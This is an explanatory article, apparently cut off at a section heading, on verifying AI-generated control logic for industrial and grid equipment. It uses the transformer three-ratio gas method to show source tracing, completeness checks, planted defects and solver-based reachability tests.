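# Verifying AI-Generated Control Logic Before Deployment in Critical Infrastructure

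## What the generated logic is and what has to be shown about it

Control logic is the set of rules people use to diagnose or operate equipment in power grids, water works, refineries and factories. A single rule can be as simple as "close the inlet valve when the tank is full", but the logic for a large plant can run to thousands of diagrams. Engineers have traditionally written it by hand from standards, manuals and customers' requirements. In the last few years, researchers and vendors have begun using large language models to write it. Verifying the generated logic before deployment means establishing that it does what its source documents require and specifies a proper response to every situation the equipment can get into.

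The main reason to generate control logic with AI is to save labour. In *Spec2Control*, a study from the automation company ABB, Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025) estimate that the control engineering for a mid-sized production plant takes a team of ten more than a year.

Much control logic runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs for as long as the plant is on. Each repetition is called a scan, and a new one typically starts every 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. The standard IEC 61131-3 defines the programming languages, including Structured Text, which resembles Pascal, and the function block diagram, in which engineers wire ready-made blocks together. Koziolek and colleagues give the example of a requirement that acid may flow into a reactor only while the reactor is more than 20 and less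 than 90 percent full. On a PLC, this becomes two comparisons that run in every scan. Other rules need memory, such as a timer or a latched alarm, which carries a value from one scan to the next so that the outputs can depend on what happened a minute ago as well as on current readings.

A diagnostic workflow is another kind of control logic, made up of executable steps and branches that turn measurements into a named fault or a recommended action. It usually runs in ordinary workflow software, outside the controller. For example, many power transformers are immersed in oil, and overheating or electrical discharge breaks the oil down into gases whose proportions indicate the fault. The Chinese standard DL/T 722-2014 describes a "three-ratio method" that uses the ratios of acetylene to ethylene, methane to hydrogen, and ethylene to ethane. A workflow built on this method takes the gas readings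 from an oil sample and returns a result such as overheating, partial discharge or arcing.

Engineers often write such reasoning down as a fault tree, a diagram that derives a fault from more basic conditions. The fault is at the top, the basic conditions are the leaves at the bottom, and logic gates connect them. An AND gate is true only if all the conditions under it hold, and an OR gate is true if at least one does. Here the leaves are comparisons, such as whether the ratio of acetylene to ethylene is below 0.1.

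In these cases, the language model writes the control logic but plays no part in running it. The controller runs a fixed set of rules that engineers can read, test and in part prove correct. Siemens also offers software that connects live AI models to its controllers, so that a model's output helps control machines in real time, according to Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production*. Checks on a fixed program do not carry over to that arrangement.

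### From the source document to the running system

Control logic passes through four stages on its way to the equipment, and an error can enter at any of them. The source document is the standard, manual or written requirement. The source model states the intended logic formally, for example as a fault tree or a decision table. The generated logic is the workflow or PLC program. The running system is that program installed on a particular machine and taking input from real sensors.

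The source documents for generated logic include control narratives, in which contractors describe in prose how a plant should behave. Koziolek and colleagues point out that these may be inexact, inconsistent and incomplete. In their tests, the model added function blocks that the narrative had not mentioned. These were harmless, because a control engineer would have added the same ones, but the model could also have added a bad block that no document called for.

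The source model can be wrong even when the document it is based on is correct. For example, a threshold of 0.1 in a table can become 1.0, an "and" between two conditions can become an "or", or "below" can become "at or below". Some projects skip the source model and go straight from prose to code, which removes one place for a mistake but leaves no formal statement to compare the code with.

Generated logic contains the kinds of errors people expect from a language model. Koziolek and colleagues compared 173 alarm settings with expert-reviewed diagrams and found that in 5 of the settings, the model had either added a value that was not in the narrative or omitted one that was.

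Correct logic can still fail in the running system, for instance when a technician connects the methane reading to the hydrogen input, or when someone edits the program after the tests. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a PLC code generator that discards all earlier check results whenever the code changes, because even a small edit to a starting value can affect several checks. They also say that the code needs fresh validation if the scan time, signal delay or vendor's toolchain changes.

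### Faithful and complete

The generated logic must be faithful and complete. It is faithful if it gives the same result as the source model for every input the source model covers. It is complete if it has a defined and intended result for every input that can occur.

A deliberately simplified case shows the difference. Suppose the source model has just two rules: an acetylene–ethylene ratio below 0.1 means overheating, and a ratio above 0.1 means discharge. A language model turns this into Structured Text:

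```
IF ratio < 0.1 THEN
    fault := 'overheating';
ELSIF ratio > 0.1 THEN
    fault := 'discharge';
END_IF;
```

This code is faithful, since it agrees with the source model wherever the model has a rule, but it is not complete. When the ratio is exactly 0.1, neither branch applies and the program assigns nothing, so `fault` keeps the previous sample's diagnosis if the PLC retains the variable. A laboratory that rounds its results will eventually produce that value. The code also has a gap when the sample contains no ethylene, because the ratio is then undefined.

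Adding an ELSE branch that returns "normal" would give every ratio a result, and a model asked to close the gap may well do this. But nobody would have decided that "normal" is the intended result at 0.1. For the logic to be complete, a person who knows what the ratio means for the transformer has to make that decision.

A workflow that is faithful to its source model is only as correct as that model. If the fault tree mistakenly contains 1.0 instead of 0.1, a faithful workflow reproduces the error, and every comparison between tree and workflow succeeds. Software engineers therefore distinguish verification, which here means checking the logic against its source, from validation, which means checking that the source is right. Verification compares two formal objects, and for logic of modest size a computer can compare them on every possible input. Validation requires the standard, the equipment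 and someone who understands both. Passing automatic tests is not enough for validation because, as Tu and colleagues warn, generated code and generated test assertions can share the same misreading of a requirement.

### The Fault2Flow pipeline

*Fault2Flow* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system that covers every stage from the standard to an executable workflow. The demonstration uses the three-ratio method of DL/T 722-2014. Language models carry out some of the system's steps, and conventional software carries out the rest.

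MinerU, an open-source extraction tool, first converts a PDF of the standard to structured text, including the tables and formulas. The language model is used only in later steps. The method depends on numerical thresholds in the tables, so a shifted column or a lost decimal point at this stage would affect everything that follows.

A language model then arranges the text as a mind map, a hierarchy of concepts, conditions and decision rules. The prompt contains one worked example. The demonstration used Qwen3-Next-80B at a temperature of zero, which minimises random variation in the output. An evolutionary optimiser called AlphaEvolve then revises the map. It maintains several separate populations of candidate versions, has the language model write new candidates from the best existing ones, and keeps those that score highest for readability and logical validity. Neither criterion measures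 agreement with the standard, so a candidate could become tidier while drifting from its source. An expert then reviews the map and can edit it directly or instruct the model to change it. In the demonstration, the expert approved the map before work continued.

A language model uses the approved map to write the fault tree in PASTA, a text notation for such trees. Each threshold becomes a leaf, and diagnoses such as "overheating below 150 °C" become gates. Experts can correct this output too, and the optimiser can rework it. Wang and colleagues report that the tree passed PASTA's built-in checks. Those checks cover only syntax and logical integrity, so a tree with a wrong threshold could pass them.

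Fixed rules handle much of the next step, which builds the workflow in n8n, a platform for chaining software actions together. Conventional code parses the fault tree and works through it from the leaves upward, creating and linking the n8n steps. It turns gates into IF/ELSE branches and leaves into input fields. The language model is used in this step only to identify which input the workflow must ask for at each leaf. This division makes a missing branch unlikely, because the code visits every node of the tree, but the model could still attach a threshold to the wrong gas.

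Finally, the language model writes test samples with their expected results, meaning whether a given fault should trigger. Software runs the samples through the workflow. If an output differs from the expected result, the model receives a record of the failure and regenerates the workflow. This repeats until the tests pass or the system reaches a set number of attempts. A mismatch alone does not show whether the workflow or the expected result was wrong. Wang and colleagues provide for expert review of mind maps, fault trees and workflow configurations, but mention none for the expected results.

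The measurements cover only part of this route. The evaluation starts from fault trees that experts had designed and engineers had converted to PASTA, so it does not measure how often the extraction, mind map and translation steps misstate a standard. Those steps are the less certain half of the route for a utility that wants to feed in a PDF and get a diagnosis.

### Industrial use

Companies already use generated control logic in engineering work, mostly as a draft that an engineer then takes over. Nearly all the figures on its benefits come from the companies that make the tools.

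Engineers at the robot manufacturer KUKA can use SemaPLC inside iiQWorks, the company's engineering software. Tu and colleagues, several of whom work at KUKA, report that PLC development time fell by an average of 45 percent across internal projects, where a typical custom project takes about one person-month of programming and debugging. The figure comes from project reports, and they describe no comparison group. Some of this code is intended for customers' sites. One practitioner reports finishing the programs for an urgent order in a day, ready for on-site commissioning after a holiday.

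ABB has tried Spec2Control on commercial projects including a desalination plant, the water supply of an offshore converter station and an asphalt works, and a team is turning the prototype into a product. Koziolek and colleagues estimate that it saves 94 to 96 percent of the labour of building a diagram. They compare five minutes of correcting formal errors with an estimated 86 to 128 minutes of manual construction. They leave out the time an engineer needs to check that the diagram does the right thing, a median of 42.8 minutes per section of the narrative, reasoning that this work remains with or without the tool. If this review is included in both totals, the saving falls to 63 to 72 percent, and the review makes up about nine tenths of the remaining labour.

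The large vendors sell assistants of the same kind. Siemens made its Eigen Engineering Agent generally available on April 20, 2026, according to Motion and Mechatronics' *Siemens Launches the Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026). The agent writes PLC code and configures devices within the company's engineering platform. Siemens reports pilots at more than 100 companies in 19 countries and claims that work is two to five times faster than by hand, with "up to 80 percent higher solution quality". Siemens does not explain in its announcement how it measured quality. The agent also checks its own output against the project's requirements before an engineer sees it, which helps catch mistakes but is not an independent check.

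Rockwell Automation has shown a platform called FactoryTalk Conductor and plans to sell it from the first quarter of 2027. iProUP's *Cómo la IA empieza a programar máquinas en fábricas* reports that AI agents propose changes to controller programs, and engineers review the changes and test them on a simulated machine before production. There is less evidence from the grid, where Wang and colleagues present a demonstration and a test on 16 transformer cases but do not report that any utility relies on the result.

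### Advising, ordering work and operating equipment

The amount of evidence required for a piece of control logic depends on what harm a wrong output can cause and on who can stop that output before it reaches the equipment.

Some logic only advises a technician. If the transformer workflow reports arcing where there is none, the technician can compare the oil temperature, ask for a second sample and lose a day. A false "normal" is worse, because it gives no reason to look further. The technician cannot be expected to notice an error from the wording. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam et al., 2026) observes that language models present correct and incorrect numbers with the same confidence and in the same format. A fixed workflow also displays a fault name in the same way whether or not the branch behind it is right. Even for advice, an engineer should be able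 to show that an expert has approved the source model, that the workflow matches it and that the workflow can reach every diagnosis.

Other generated logic issues work orders. *Large Language Models integration in Smart Grids* (Madani, Tavasoli and colleagues, 2025) includes among its possible uses a system that locates a fault, proposes the repair and identifies the tools, parts and staff for it. Such an order can commit a crew or take a transformer out of service before anyone rechecks the diagnosis. The proof must therefore also cover bad inputs that a technician might have caught by eye, such as a missing reading, a sample from the wrong transformer or a result that arrives twice.

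Logic that operates equipment needs the most evidence. In the reactor example, a wrong comparison opens or closes a valve within a scan, too quickly for anyone to intervene. Rojas and colleagues note that a missed violation of a grid operating limit can damage equipment or cause a blackout. Showing that such logic agrees with the source on single sets of readings is not enough. The evidence must also cover sequences, timing, failed sensors and the plant's response to the outputs. Tu and colleagues leave final acceptance to plant-specific tests and commissioning under an engineer's direction, even for code that has passed all of their tool's checks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight partner agencies also addressed the question in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Marcus Fowler of the security vendor Darktrace Federal,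 speaking to SC Media, interpreted it as a call for caution about relying on language models for safety decisions.

Logic can move from one of these levels to another without any change to its rules. A three-ratio workflow in n8n may at first only display its result to a technician. If somebody later adds a step that sends the result to the maintenance system, the workflow now orders work, although its diagnostic branches have not changed. The evidence that was sufficient when the workflow only gave advice does not cover this new use.

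## Establishing that the source model is right and complete

A faithful workflow copies any error in its source model, so engineers have to establish that the model is correct and complete before they compare the workflow with it. If the model leaves out a case, they can't use it to check whether the workflow handles that case properly.

Accident records suggest that this stage deserves a large share of the effort. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analysed 34 incidents involving control systems for a booklet first published in 1995. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44 percent of them. Changes after commissioning accounted for 20 percent, design and implementation for 15, operation and maintenance for 15, and installation and commissioning for 6. The second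 edition, HSE's *Out of control* (2003), kept the analysis unchanged because the regulator considered the findings still valid. But 44 percent is only 15 incidents, and people wrote all of those specifications. The figures are a reason to check specifications closely, but they don't measure how often a language model gets one wrong.

O'Reilly's *Control*, a chapter of the accident collection *What Went Wrong?*, describes such a case. A site used its water supply for firefighting and had a low-pressure alarm so that staff could switch to another supply. Someone shut off the water by mistake, and the pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm from sounding. The alarm detected low pressure, as specified, but the designers had wanted to know whether water was available. Checking the alarm against its specification would therefore not have revealed the problem.

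To establish that a source model is right and complete, an engineer traces every threshold and branch to a clause of the source document, lists all combinations of inputs, defines a result for each, and then freezes the version. The three-ratio method for transformer oil is small enough to work through in full.

### The ratios, codes and faults

*变压器油中溶解气体分析和判断导则* (AQSIQ, 2001), China's national standard GB/T 7252-2001, presents the method in two tables. The first converts each gas ratio to a code of 0, 1 or 2.

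| Value of the ratio | Acetylene/ethylene | Methane/hydrogen | Ethylene/ethane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| At least 0.1, below 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 1, below 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| At least 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The codes are labels and do not always rise with the ratio. For methane/hydrogen, the lowest range has code 1 and the middle range has code 0. Someone could easily mistake this order for an error and change it.

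The second table turns the three codes into a fault. The last column here counts the combinations that each row covers.

| Acetylene/ethylene | Methane/hydrogen | Ethylene/ethane | Diagnosis | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Overheating below 150 °C | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | Overheating, 150–300 °C | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Overheating, 300–700 °C | 1 |
| 0 | any | 2 | Overheating above 700 °C | 3 |
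| 0 | 1 | 0 | Partial discharge | 1 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | any | Low-energy discharge | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | any | Low-energy discharge with overheating | 3 |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | any | Arc discharge | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | any | Arc discharge with overheating | 3 |

Suppose a laboratory finds 100 microlitres of hydrogen per litre of oil, 200 of methane, 50 of ethane, 200 of ethylene and 4 of acetylene. The ratios are 0.02, 2 and 4, the codes are 0-2-2, and the diagnosis is overheating above 700 °C.

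The Fault2Flow demonstration used a different document, the power-industry standard DL/T 722-2014. Wang and colleagues take the three ratios, the 0.1 threshold and the diagnosis "overheating below 150 °C" from it, and all of these match the tables above. A utility that follows DL/T 722-2014 still has to read every value and row from that document, because a method can carry over into a later standard with a line changed.

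The international standard IEC 60599 uses the same three ratios without the codes. It gives each fault its own set of ranges, which the Chinese standard reprints from the 1999 edition. The IEC ranges require an ethylene/ethane ratio above 4 for overheating above 700 °C, whereas the Chinese code table sets the threshold at 3. A sample with ratios of 0.05, 2 and 3.5 therefore indicates overheating above 700 °C under the Chinese code table but between 300 and 700 °C under the IEC ranges. A language model exposed to both schemes could put a 4 where the Chinese table's 3 belongs, and an engineer who knows the IEC values might not notice the error.

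### Tracing each item to a clause

For every item in the source model, the engineer records the document, its edition and the clause that supports the item. A few entries for the three-ratio model might look like this:

| Item in the source model | Support |
|---|---|
| Acetylene/ethylene of at least 0.1 and below 3 gives code 1 | GB/T 7252-2001, clause 10.2.1, code table, second and third rows |
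| Codes 0-1-0 give "partial discharge" | Clause 10.2.1, fault table |
| Calculate the ratios only if there is reason to suspect a fault | Clause 10.2.2(a) |
| A dash in the laboratory report means "not analysed" | Clause 8.4.4(b) |
| Codes 0-0-0 give "no diagnosis, refer to an expert" | No clause; decision of a named engineer |

The edition matters because clause numbers can change between editions. For example, the basic gas ratios are in clause 5.4 of the third edition of IEC 60599. An item not based on a clause is acceptable if someone with the right knowledge has decided on it and signed for it. Otherwise, the language model may have invented it.

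The reader should compare the numbers with an image of the official page, since text extraction can change them. One machine-read copy of GB/T 7252-2001 on the web has ">3" for the highest range, although the range before it ends at "<3", so a ratio of exactly 3 would have no code. In another row, "≥" has become the Chinese character 李. Elsewhere, a permitted measurement error of 10 percent has become "1000". Anyone would notice the stray character, but ">3" looks like an ordinary threshold.

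It also helps to have a second person enter the thresholds from the standard without seeing the model's values, and then have software compare the two lists. Someone who already sees "1.0" on the screen is more likely to accept it.

The source document itself can also be wrong. The Duval triangle, another diagnostic method, uses the relative amounts of methane, ethylene and acetylene. In one version of *The Duval triangle explained in 3 minutes*, a short guide from the transformer-equipment maker Reinhausen, the worked example uses hydrogen instead of acetylene and arrives at a hydrogen share of 60.1 percent. Applying the correct method to the same readings would give an acetylene share of 0.4 percent. The version on Reinhausen's shop site has the same numbers, but with the hydrogen and acetylene readings swapped, and correctly uses acetylene. A language model could follow the first version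 exactly and produce a rule based on the wrong gas.

The circulating copy of the Chinese standard contains a conflict. An acetylene/ethylene code of 2, meaning a ratio of at least 3, indicates arc discharge. Arcing is a high-energy fault, but the reprinted IEC ranges for high-energy discharge include only acetylene/ethylene ratios from 0.6 to 2.5. For a sample with ratios of 5, 0.3 and 2, the code table gives arc discharge and the IEC ranges give low-energy discharge. For ratios of 0.8, 0.3 and 4, the code table gives low-energy discharge and the IEC ranges give high-energy discharge. Either the copy or one of the tables could be wrong. The engineer has to check the official print and DL/T 722-2014 rather than accept whichever row the language model extracted, and ask a transformer specialist if the conflict remains.

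### Rules outside the tables

Tracing should also run in the other direction, from each relevant clause to the model, to find missing conditions. In this standard, several important conditions are in the prose around the tables.

The ratios are meaningful only if the amount of gas, or its rate of increase, gives reason to suspect a fault. For transformers at 220 kV and below, the standard calls for attention at 150 microlitres per litre of total hydrocarbons, 5 of acetylene or 150 of hydrogen. Suppose a healthy transformer has 20 of hydrogen, 10 of methane, 10 of ethane, 15 of ethylene and no acetylene, and these levels are not rising. Its ratios are 0, 0.5 and 1.5, so its codes are 0-0-1 and the table returns "overheating below 150 °C". A workflow built from the tables alone would send technicians to look for a fault that the standard gives no reason to suspect.

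To turn this precondition into logic, an expert has to judge which combinations of gas level and growth rate allow the diagnosis to proceed. A simple "if any limit is exceeded" rule is not enough because, according to the standard, a rapid rise can indicate a problem even when the amounts are below the limits, and a transformer above the limits can count as normal if its gas is increasing slowly.

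Another clause covers a new fault that develops when gas from earlier is still present. If the ratios have changed since the last sample, the engineer subtracts the earlier readings and calculates the ratios from the increases. Suppose ethylene has risen from 60 to 120 and ethane from 60 to 70. The latest readings give a ratio of 1.7 and code 1, whereas the increases give a ratio of 6 and code 2. With a methane/hydrogen code of 2 and very little acetylene, the diagnosis changes from a fault at 300–700 °C to one above 700 °C. The workflow therefore needs the previous sample as an input, and a defined result for when there is no previous sample or a gas has decreased.

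Gas in the main tank can also come from the tap changer, which many transformers use to adjust the voltage under load. Its normal switching produces gases like those of a low-energy discharge, so if its oil leaks into the main tank, the ratios can falsely suggest a discharge there. The standard treats an acetylene/hydrogen ratio above 2 as a sign of such contamination. The three-ratio tables do not include that ratio, so a model that contains only the tables cannot check for contamination.

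### Giving every combination a result

Each of the three ratios has three possible codes, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. All of them are physically possible, because the amounts of the five gases can vary enough to set each ratio independently. The fault table covers 25 of them, leaving 0-0-0 and 0-1-1 without a diagnosis.

The source model needs an explicit result for both, and "normal" is the wrong one. The gas readings have already given reason to suspect a fault before anyone uses the table. An unlisted code means that the method cannot identify the fault, so the suspicion remains. Similarly, under the Chinese standard, samples outside the IEC ranges may indicate a mixture of faults or a new fault on top of existing gas, and a graphical method can show the nearest match. Older methods also have such a result. According to *An adaptive multi-fuzzy logic model for diagnosing transformer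 faults* (2026), Doernenburg's ratio method returns "non-diagnosable" if a sample does not meet two initial conditions.

A suitable result for 0-0-0 and 0-1-1 would be "fault suspected, type not determined: refer to an expert". The model should list both codes rather than rely on a general ELSE branch, which would also catch any combination that a programming error had left without a branch, and so hide the error. If both codes have their own rows, no valid code should reach the ELSE branch, so it can report an internal fault.

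Each ratio can also be undefined, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, 37 of which have at least one undefined ratio. Under the standard, "0" in a laboratory report means that the amount was below the detection limit, and a dash means that nobody analysed the gas. Software easily confuses the two. A program that reads the dash as zero treats a missing acetylene measurement as proof that there is no acetylene, and then rules out every discharge diagnosis that depends on acetylene.

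Laboratories testing equipment in service need to detect hydrogen down to about 5 microlitres per litre, so a true zero means less than that. If methane is 30, the methane/hydrogen ratio is above 6 and the code must be 2. If methane is 4, the ratio is only known to be above 0.8, and the code could be 0 or 2. Ordinary division loses this distinction, because in JavaScript, the language of n8n's expressions, 30 divided by 0 and 4 divided by 0 both give infinity, which passes the test "at least 1".

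The simplest complete rule returns "no diagnosis: reading missing or below the detection limit" for all 37 combinations. This loses seven usable results, because in those combinations the fault table gives the same diagnosis whatever the undefined code would have been. For example, the ethane reading doesn't affect the diagnosis once the acetylene/ethylene code is 1 or 2. The expert should decide whether to use these seven diagnoses, and may prefer to take a new sample.

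The model also needs a rule for measurement error. According to the standard, repeat tests at concentrations above 10 microlitres per litre may differ by 10 percent of their mean, and the error in a ratio can reach 20 percent. The error can be greater at lower concentrations. If the measured ratio is 2.9, the true ratio could therefore be anywhere from about 2.3 to 3.5, on either side of the threshold at 3. The model can look up the codes at both ends of this range and report both diagnoses if they differ. Without such a rule, the workflow displays only one fault name even when another fault is possible.

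### How well the method itself performs

A complete source model that matches the standard line for line can still give a wrong diagnosis, because the method is an approximation. *An adaptive multi-fuzzy logic model for diagnosing transformer faults* identifies fixed rules as a weakness of conventional methods, particularly when a transformer has several faults at once. The three-ratio table has rows for a discharge combined with overheating, but none for two hot spots at different temperatures. A sample from a transformer with two such hot spots would still get a code, and probably a single diagnosis. Under the Chinese standard, engineers should consider the gas results together with the transformer's construction, maintenance history and electrical tests before reaching a conclusion.

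A utility can measure this by applying the approved model to old samples from transformers that were later opened and inspected. It should count the samples left undiagnosed as well as the right and wrong diagnoses. If the method diagnoses 80 of 100 inspected transformers and gets 72 right, its accuracy is 90 percent on those it diagnoses but 72 percent overall, and a published figure could be either. Accuracy also depends on the mix of faults in the samples, since a method that recognises severe arcing may do poorly on mild overheating, so the utility should break its results down by type of fault.

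If the results are poor, the remedy is to use another method or add a test. If the utility instead adjusted thresholds in the generated workflow, its logic would match neither the standard nor any other approved source.

### Reviewing a model that AI has drafted

One engineer can read a whole table of 27 combinations in an afternoon. Models of entire plants are much larger, and AI may have drafted them from hundreds of pages of description, so the reviewer needs the draft in a form that makes its assumptions visible.

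Idaho National Laboratory, a US nuclear research centre, is developing such a form for fault trees. In *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition* (Kim, Souza and colleagues, 2026), a language model fills in an intermediate schema before any tree exists. The schema links each safety function to a configuration, a system, its components and the ways they can fail. In the paper's example, a cooling system removes heat through two redundant trains, each with a pump and a heat exchanger. The model first identifies these items, then connects them in a separate step. It then picks failure modes from a fixed list, such as "fail to start" and "fail to run" for a pump, so it cannot make up its own.

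An analyst reviews the result in a web interface and marks each node for inclusion, exclusion or further review. The analyst can also add missing items and correct the links. A chat assistant helps trace where an item appears in the intermediate files, but it cannot change the model. The approved version is saved as JSON, a structured text format, and is the authoritative input for the fault tree.

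Fixed rules then convert statements about success into statements about failure, which swaps AND and OR gates. A train works only if its pump and heat exchanger both work, so it fails if either one fails, which is an OR gate. If one train is enough, cooling is lost only when both trains fail, which is an AND gate. If the plant needs both trains in hot weather, that AND gate is wrong even though the conversion was correct. The reviewer has to catch the false assumption in the schema, where it appears as a plain statement about redundancy.

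Kim and colleagues also propose comparing the combinations of failures that cause the top event in generated trees with those in expert-built ones. They have not yet applied the framework to nuclear case studies, so there are no figures on how many errors analysts find in a schema or how long the review takes.

*Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (Marandi, Hu and Modarres, 2025) gives some evidence of how many errors to expect in a draft. The researchers used GPT-4 to build a diagnostic model of a nuclear plant's auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies emergency cooling water. After each of three generation steps, another call to a language model checked the output and could send it back. The researchers repeated the process five times and compared the results with the system description by hand. The correct model had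 105 elements, and on average 5.4 of them were wrong in each run. The AND and OR gates had the lowest accuracy, with an average of 30.8 out of 33 correct.

Even at about 95 percent accuracy, one wrong gate can hide a failure. One function in the model requires all three water storage tanks, joined by an AND gate. Suppose two tanks each have a 90 percent chance of working and the third has failed. The function then has no chance of success, but if the language model had written OR instead of AND, the calculated chance would be 99 percent. Marandi and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not reflect the effect of losing a critical node, and that a single omission can break the chain of reasoning and produce a misleading diagnosis. They consider expert review essential. Their test system was also fairly simple, and the framework assumes well-structured documentation, which older plants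 may not have.

Many fault trees exist only as drawings, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *JFTA-Bench* that AI models lose structural information when they read trees from images. They propose a text format that lets software check a tree's syntax and structure. They used it to assemble 126 trees with an average of 140 nodes. Experts wrote three of the trees, language models drafted the rest, and experts reviewed the drafts. Automatic checks can free the reviewer from looking for broken links, but they would not catch a threshold entered as 1.0 instead of 0.1, because both values are valid in the format.

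### Freezing the model and planting six defects

Once the tracing is finished and every combination has a result, the engineer freezes the source model and records its version number, the edition of each source document, the decisions that no clause supports, and a cryptographic hash of the file. The hash is a short value that changes if anyone edits the file. Everyone who generates or tests the workflow then uses that version. If a test later reveals a mistake in the model, the engineer corrects it under a new version number and traces the affected items again.

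An engineer can test what each check detects by planting known defects in the transformer logic. Six defects are useful here, each planted in a separate, otherwise correct copy of the logic so that one cannot hide another.

| Defect | Location | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong boundary | Workflow | The top range for ethylene/ethane is ">3" instead of "≥3". A ratio of exactly 3 gets no code. |
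| "Normal" by default | Workflow | An added branch returns "normal" for codes 0-0-0 and 0-1-1, where the source model refers the case to an expert. |
| Exchanged conclusions | Workflow | Codes 0-1-0 return "overheating, 150–300 °C", and codes 0-2-0 return "partial discharge". |
| Contradictory condition | Workflow | The test for arc discharge requires an acetylene/ethylene ratio of at least 3, but comes after a branch that admits only ratios below 0.1. The workflow never reports arc discharge. |
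| Misread threshold | Source model, then workflow | The lowest acetylene/ethylene threshold is 1.0 instead of 0.1. |
| Zero or missing reading | Input data, with no branch to handle it | The laboratory did not analyse acetylene. The workflow reads the dash as zero and rules out a discharge. |

The wrong boundary can affect real samples. Laboratories record gas readings to two significant figures, so pairs such as 150 and 50, which give a ratio of exactly 3, do occur. The error is more dangerous when combined with the "normal" branch. A sample with ratios of 0.02, 2 and exactly 3 should indicate overheating above 700 °C, but if its missing code falls through to that branch, the technician sees "normal".

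Reviewing the source model provides the correct answers needed to recognise the first four defects, but does not directly reveal them, because they are only in the workflow. For example, no later check can show that "normal" is the wrong result for 0-0-0 unless someone has decided what 0-0-0 should return. The review also establishes that a missing reading needs its own result, but cannot show whether the workflow gives that result.

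The misread threshold changes the diagnosis for a sample with ratios of 0.5, 0.5 and 4. Under the standard, the sample's codes are 1-0-2, which indicate a low-energy discharge. With the threshold at 1.0, the codes become 0-0-2, which indicate overheating above 700 °C. Here the workflow and the source model share the mistake, so neither comparing the two nor running test cases derived from the model will reveal it. Fault2Flow's verification would not catch it either, since Wang and colleagues compare the workflow with the fault tree and not with the standard.

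A known case in which somebody opened the transformer and found signs of discharge might expose the effect later, but only if the sample had an acetylene/ethylene ratio between 0.1 and 1. Engineers would then still have to work out whether the method, the measurement or the model was at fault. Somebody who compares the 0.1 in clause 10.2.1 of the standard with the model's 1.0 finds the error directly, and this is the only stage at which anyone makes that comparison.

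## Testing that every path can be reached

The frozen source model lists every result the transformer workflow must be able to give, including the nine diagnoses, "refer to an expert", and "no diagnosis" for a missing reading. Before comparing the generated workflow with the model in detail, an engineer should check that the workflow can give each of these results. If it can never report arc discharge, nobody will notice in ordinary use, because a sample from an arcing transformer will get a different answer.

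For each result, the engineer first looks for a drawn route that leads to it, then for a gas sample that meets every condition along that route. The engineer then runs the workflow on the sample to see whether the sample follows the route.

### Searching the diagram for a route

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), which analyzes 6,003 public n8n workflows, explains that each workflow is a graph of steps and the connections between them. To check that every result can be reached, software starts at the input form and follows the connections, marking each step it reaches until it finds no new ones. If a result is still unmarked, no path leads to it from the form. A second search runs backward from the results. Any step it misses is a dead end, and a sample sent there would never get an answer.

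These searches catch wiring errors that a workflow platform may accept without a warning. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from LangGraph, a framework for connecting AI agents. In one, a developer created a step but never connected it, and LangGraph compiled the workflow anyway. In the other, the code sent control to "researcher_tool_node", but the step's name was "researcher_tools". In the transformer workflow, a search would show that nobody had drawn a "no diagnosis" branch for the missing acetylene reading.

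A shared error handler can make the backward search useless. If every step connects to the handler and the search counts the handler as an end, every step appears to reach an end. The engineer should therefore count only the results listed in the source model as ends.

### Finding an input that can take the route

The planted contradictory condition passes the graph search because the diagram has a "yes" connection from the test "acetylene/ethylene below 0.1" to the test "acetylene/ethylene at least 3", and another from there to "arc discharge". But no sample can take this route, because no ratio is both below 0.1 and at least 3.

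To show this automatically, the engineer collects the conditions along the route and gives them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Multiplying both sides by the amount of ethylene, which must be above zero for the ratio to exist, removes the division:

```
acetylene <  0.1 × ethylene
acetylene >= 3   × ethylene
```

The solver finds that no amounts satisfy both lines. This proves that no sample can reach the branch, whereas a million random samples that all missed it would only suggest this.

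If the conditions can all be true at once, the solver returns values that satisfy them. For the branch that reports overheating at 300–700 °C, it might return 60 microlitres per litre of hydrogen, 120 of methane, 50 of ethane, 100 of ethylene and 2 of acetylene. The ratios are 0.02, 2 and 2, which give the codes 0-2-1 and indicate that fault.

The solver's answer depends on the input limits the engineer supplies. Without a rule that gas amounts cannot be negative, the solver may report that a route can be reached because a hydrogen reading of −5 would lead to it. If the limits are too narrow, it may report that a route cannot be reached when readings from a badly damaged transformer would follow it. A solver can also run out of time on complicated arithmetic, and the engineer should then treat the route as unproven.

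Some paths should be unreachable. In the approved source model, no valid sample should reach the ELSE branch that reports an internal fault, so the engineer can use the solver to search for one that does. In the copy with the planted ">3" boundary, the solver would find a sample with an ethylene/ethane ratio of exactly 3. The reachability test is therefore also a partial test of completeness. It doesn't expose the misread threshold or the exchanged conclusions, because each result in those copies can still be reached by at least one sample.

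The three-ratio method is small enough to test without a solver, since a script can try one sample from each of the 64 combinations of defined and undefined codes. Larger logic has too many routes to try each one. Ten yes/no tests in a row, with the branches rejoining after each test, give 1,024 routes, and thirty give more than a billion. For larger logic, engineers check only whether some input reaches each branch and each result, and use a solver to search for a suitable route.

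Logic with memory is even harder to test. If a PLC opens a branch only after a timer has run for 50 scans, the conditions for reaching that branch have to describe all 50 scans. Model checking suits such cases better because it searches sequences of states.

### Running the workflow on that input

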